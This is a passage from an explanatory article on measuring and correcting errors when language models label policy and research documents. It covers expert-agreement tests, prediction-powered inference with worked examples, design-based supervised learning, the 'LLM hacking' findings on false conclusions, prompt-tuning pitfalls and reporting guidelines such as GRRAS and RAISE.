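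The researchers then added each of four models to the panels and tested whether agreement changed. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano caused no significant change overall, so the researchers describe both as indistinguishable from experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly lowered agreement. Both were far too lenient when judging whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, yet one of the Gemini models judged that it met eight of the ten criteria and the other judged that it met all ten.

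Finding no significant difference doesn't show that a model is as good as an expert, especially with only 24 papers. A small sample makes this comparison easier for a model to pass, whereas it makes the alternative annotator test harder. The scoring may also have understated any difference. If it averaged agreement over all six pairs in a panel of three experts and the model, three of those pairs would contain only experts. The average would then fall by only five points if the model agreed with the experts ten points less than they agreed with each other.

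It is also unclear how well the panel's three experts agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for the multiple-choice questions was 0.34, but at least two of them gave the same answer in 310 of 336 cases (92%). The researchers decided that alpha didn't reflect the broader pattern and designed their own agreement scores.

But agreement between two people out of three is easy to reach. If a question has two possible answers, at least two of the three must agree. Suppose it has three, and each person, without reading the paper, picks the same answer 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. At least two will still agree in about 91% of cases. All three experts agreed on most questions, so they clearly weren't guessing, but the 92% is not a reason to dismiss the low alpha.

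The overall scores also did not show specific failures. A human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions within the papers. GPT-5 found one of them when given the full papers and 12 when given only the passages that contained them. GPT-5 Nano misread a table and wrongly reported that a study had no proper controls. A department that wanted a model to find conflicting clauses in a long regulation would have to test that task directly.

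### Correcting a total with a random sample

A model that fails these tests can still help to estimate a total, provided experts measure its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how. The model labels every document, experts label a random sample, and the model's average error in the sample corrects its overall figure:

corrected share = model's share in all documents − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

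Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 documents as containing a record-keeping duty. Experts label a random 100 of them blind. The model flagged 30 of the 100, of which the experts reject 12, and they add four that it missed, which leaves 22. The corrected share is

0.30 − (0.30 − 0.22) = 0.22

The ministry should therefore report 22%, or about 220 documents, instead of 300.

To calculate the uncertainty, score each of the 12 false flags as +1, each of the four misses as −1 and the other 84 documents as 0. The average of these errors is 0.08 and their variance is 0.16 − 0.08², or about 0.154. The 95% interval is then

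0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.154 / 100)

or 14.3% to 29.7%. The experts' 100 labels alone, with no model, also give 22%, with an interval of 13.9% to 30.1%. The model's labels for the other 900 documents have made the interval less than one percentage point narrower. (Having read a tenth of the collection would shrink both intervals slightly, by the same proportion.)

If the 1,000 documents were a sample from a larger body of law, the model's 30% would be uncertain too. The corrected interval would then be 13.8% to 30.2%, slightly wider than the interval from the experts alone.

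A refinement prevents the model from making the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version that gives the model's labels a weight, λ:

corrected share = experts' share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all documents − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight here is about 0.54, which narrows the interval to between 15.5% and 28.5%. To get the same precision without the model, the experts would have to read about 50 more documents.

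The gain is larger when the model makes fewer mistakes. If the experts had rejected only three of the 30 flags and added one, the corrected share would be 28%, plus or minus 3.9 percentage points. The experts' labels alone would also give 28%, but plus or minus 8.8 points.

In general, the unweighted correction helps only if the variance of the model's errors is smaller than the variance of the experts' labels. Rare labels have little variance, so the correction helps with them only if the model is very accurate. In the opening example, where the model and the lawyer agreed on 92% of clauses, the variance is 0.08 for the model's errors and 0.09 for the lawyer's labels, so the correction would hardly narrow the interval.

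The method works better for common themes in large consultations. For the most common theme in the comments on learner-only booking of driving tests, the transport tool's blind and assisted scores implied true shares of about 32% and 42%. If experts labelled a random 400 of the 36,938 comments blind and disagreed with the tool on 15% of them, the corrected share would be accurate to within about four points, which would be enough to distinguish 32% from 42%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning how many expert labels a study needs.

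The method assumes that the experts' labels are right, and anchoring would weaken the correction. Suppose the experts in the 1,000-document example had seen the model's answers and accepted half of its errors, rejecting six flags and adding two. The corrected share would be 26% instead of 22%, and the interval would be narrower because the model would seem more accurate than it is.

### Comparing groups of documents

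Researchers usually want more than one total, because they may be comparing how common duties are in two countries' laws. A model's errors can create a false difference between the countries. Suppose 20% of clauses contain duties in both countries, but the model finds all of them in the first country and only half in the second. It classifies 95% of the clauses correctly overall, yet it reports 20% for the first country and 10% for the second. Adding more clauses doesn't correct this difference and makes it look more certain.

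Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect of such errors in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. Even when 90% of the labels were correct, the analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their remedy is design-based supervised learning. Researchers choose documents at random for experts to read, and record each document's probability of selection, π. They then use the experts' labels to train a second model, which predicts what an expert would say from the language model's label and other facts about the document. Every document gets a corrected label:

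- if no expert read it, the corrected label is the prediction;
- if an expert read it, the corrected label is the prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / π.

The researchers run their analysis on these corrected labels.

The 1,000-document example shows why this works, with the model's own flags as the predictions. Each document had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so π is 0.1. A false flag gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1, or −9, and a miss gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1, or +10. These labels make sense only as part of the total, because each document the experts read represents ten in the collection. The 12 false flags in the sample lower the collection's total by 120, and the four misses raise it by 40. The total falls from 300 to 220, which is again 22%.

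Because the method uses the selection probabilities, experts can read a larger share of the documents that matter most. In the MIT governance map, they could read a random 50 of the 107 federal documents with the top score for governance failure, and a random 100 of the other 577. If they confirmed 40 of the first group and found three missed documents in the second, the estimated total would be 107 × 0.80 + 577 × 0.03, or about 103 of the 684 documents (15%). Combining the two samples without weighting them would give 43 out of 150, or 29%, because the sample contains too many top-rated documents.

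Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and reported low bias and valid confidence intervals in all of them. The guarantee holds no matter how biased the model is, but only if every document has some chance of being selected for expert review. If annexes can't be selected, for example, no formula can correct the model's errors in them.

### How the choice of model and prompt changed conclusions

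In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected model labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with each set of model labels.

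A result counted as a false effect if the model's labels showed a significant difference and the human labels didn't, and as a missed effect if only the human labels showed one. The table shows the results for the models with the lowest and highest overall error rates, and for labels picked at random.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False effect, where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
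| Missed effect, where human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Effect in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong conclusions overall | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. The better model missed far fewer real effects than the small one, but reported false ones just as often. Random labels seldom produce a false effect because they are equally wrong for both groups, whereas a model's errors often differ between groups, as in the example of the two countries. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% on average.

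Baumann and colleagues call such errors "LLM hacking", whether they are accidental or deliberate. A researcher who tried all the models and prompts could have found a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Where there was a real effect, the researcher could have hidden it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. With only the seven best models, false effects were still possible for about 70% of hypotheses.

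Common signs of quality did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time, and agreement between human annotators did not predict how often the models' labels would do so. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound conclusions either, because the test compares individual labels and can't show whether the errors favour one group of documents.

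The researchers could explain only about 15% of the variation in the errors. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1% of that explained portion. This means no style of prompt is reliably safe, and a small change in wording can still reverse a particular conclusion.

Some of these errors are less alarming than they sound. A p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion, and error rates reached about 70% near the 0.05 threshold, though they remained substantial far from it. The models are also old now. But the researchers had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the tasks were probably easier than real ones.

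### How well expert labels repaired the conclusions

The simplest fix was to replace the model's labels with expert ones wherever experts had read the text. This barely helped. False effects still appeared in 30% to 38% of cases because the uncorrected labels far outnumbered the expert ones. Using 100 human labels without the model's labels reduced false effects to around 10%.

Design-based supervised learning also greatly reduced false effects. A related method, which sends people the texts that a model is most likely to have mislabelled, brought false effects down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the share of missed or reversed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with the simple mixture. The corrected intervals are wide because 100 labels contain limited information, so many real differences are no longer significant.

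Using 1,000 human labels and no model reduced wrong conclusions to about 20% overall, a lower average rate than any method that used a model. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to collect as many expert labels as they can. When experts can read only a very small sample, adding labels from a strong model can still reduce the overall risk.

A ministry has to decide whether it would be worse to report a false difference or to miss a real one. If it plans to announce that small firms face more duties than large ones, a corrected estimate is worth the loss of sensitivity. If it is only looking for differences to investigate further, the uncorrected labels may be good enough for a first list.

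### Why to fix the prompt first, and recheck each new version

Both correction methods estimate the model's errors from documents that experts have read. The estimate is fair only if nobody has used those documents to improve the prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues make this a condition of their method, requiring the model to be independent of the data used to measure its errors.

If a team keeps rewriting its prompt until the model matches the experts on all 100 documents in the sample, the measured error is zero and so is the correction. The variance of the errors is also zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. The model may still mislabel many of the other 900 documents.

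The team can avoid this by developing the prompt on one set of documents, then keeping the model, prompt and settings unchanged while comparing the model's labels with the experts' on a second set. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tested. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the team tried only one prompt or tried 20 and reported the one with the most convenient result.

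They point out that each rewording of a prompt in effect creates a different annotator. So does a new model version. In the 1,000-document example, the correction of minus eight points applies to one model with one prompt. If an upgraded version flags 24% of the documents and the ministry still subtracts eight points, it will publish 16%, although the documents haven't changed.

If the original labels were blind, the ministry can recheck by running the new version on the same 100 documents and calculating a new correction, without any further reading. This works only if nobody has tuned the new version on those labels and they weren't in its training data. Labels from assisted review are less suitable because they are biased towards the old version. A new consultation needs new labels in any case.

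### What reporting guidelines ask for

In 2011, Jan Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) for health care research. Under GRRAS, researchers should describe the raters and their training, explain how they chose the sample and its size, and state whether the raters worked independently. They should also report how uncertain their agreement estimates are. An evaluation like that of Consult would therefore have to state that both reviewers started from the tool's answers.

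GRRAS predates large language models, so it doesn't cover reporting the prompt or the model version. The more recent Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) guidance covers AI use in systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. Under RAISE, authors should disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements and justify its use, and they are responsible for the result.

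Baumann and colleagues add that researchers should publish the model's labels and the human labels with their code. Calderon and colleagues want researchers who use the alternative annotator test to report the panel's expertise and agreement, why they chose their allowance, and how many experts the model beat.

None of this guidance is specific to policy documents. A ministry that followed it would still have to decide whether to count articles, clauses or individual duties, which edition of a law to use, and how to record a dispute that its lawyers can't settle. The 2026 guidance from ISO and IEC is closer in subject but doesn't set out a method for checking a model's output.

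GRRAS also covers agreement between raters, but not the totals that officials calculate from the labels. A department could follow it fully, publish a kappa with its confidence interval, and still report a theme's share to one decimal place without correcting for the model's errors.
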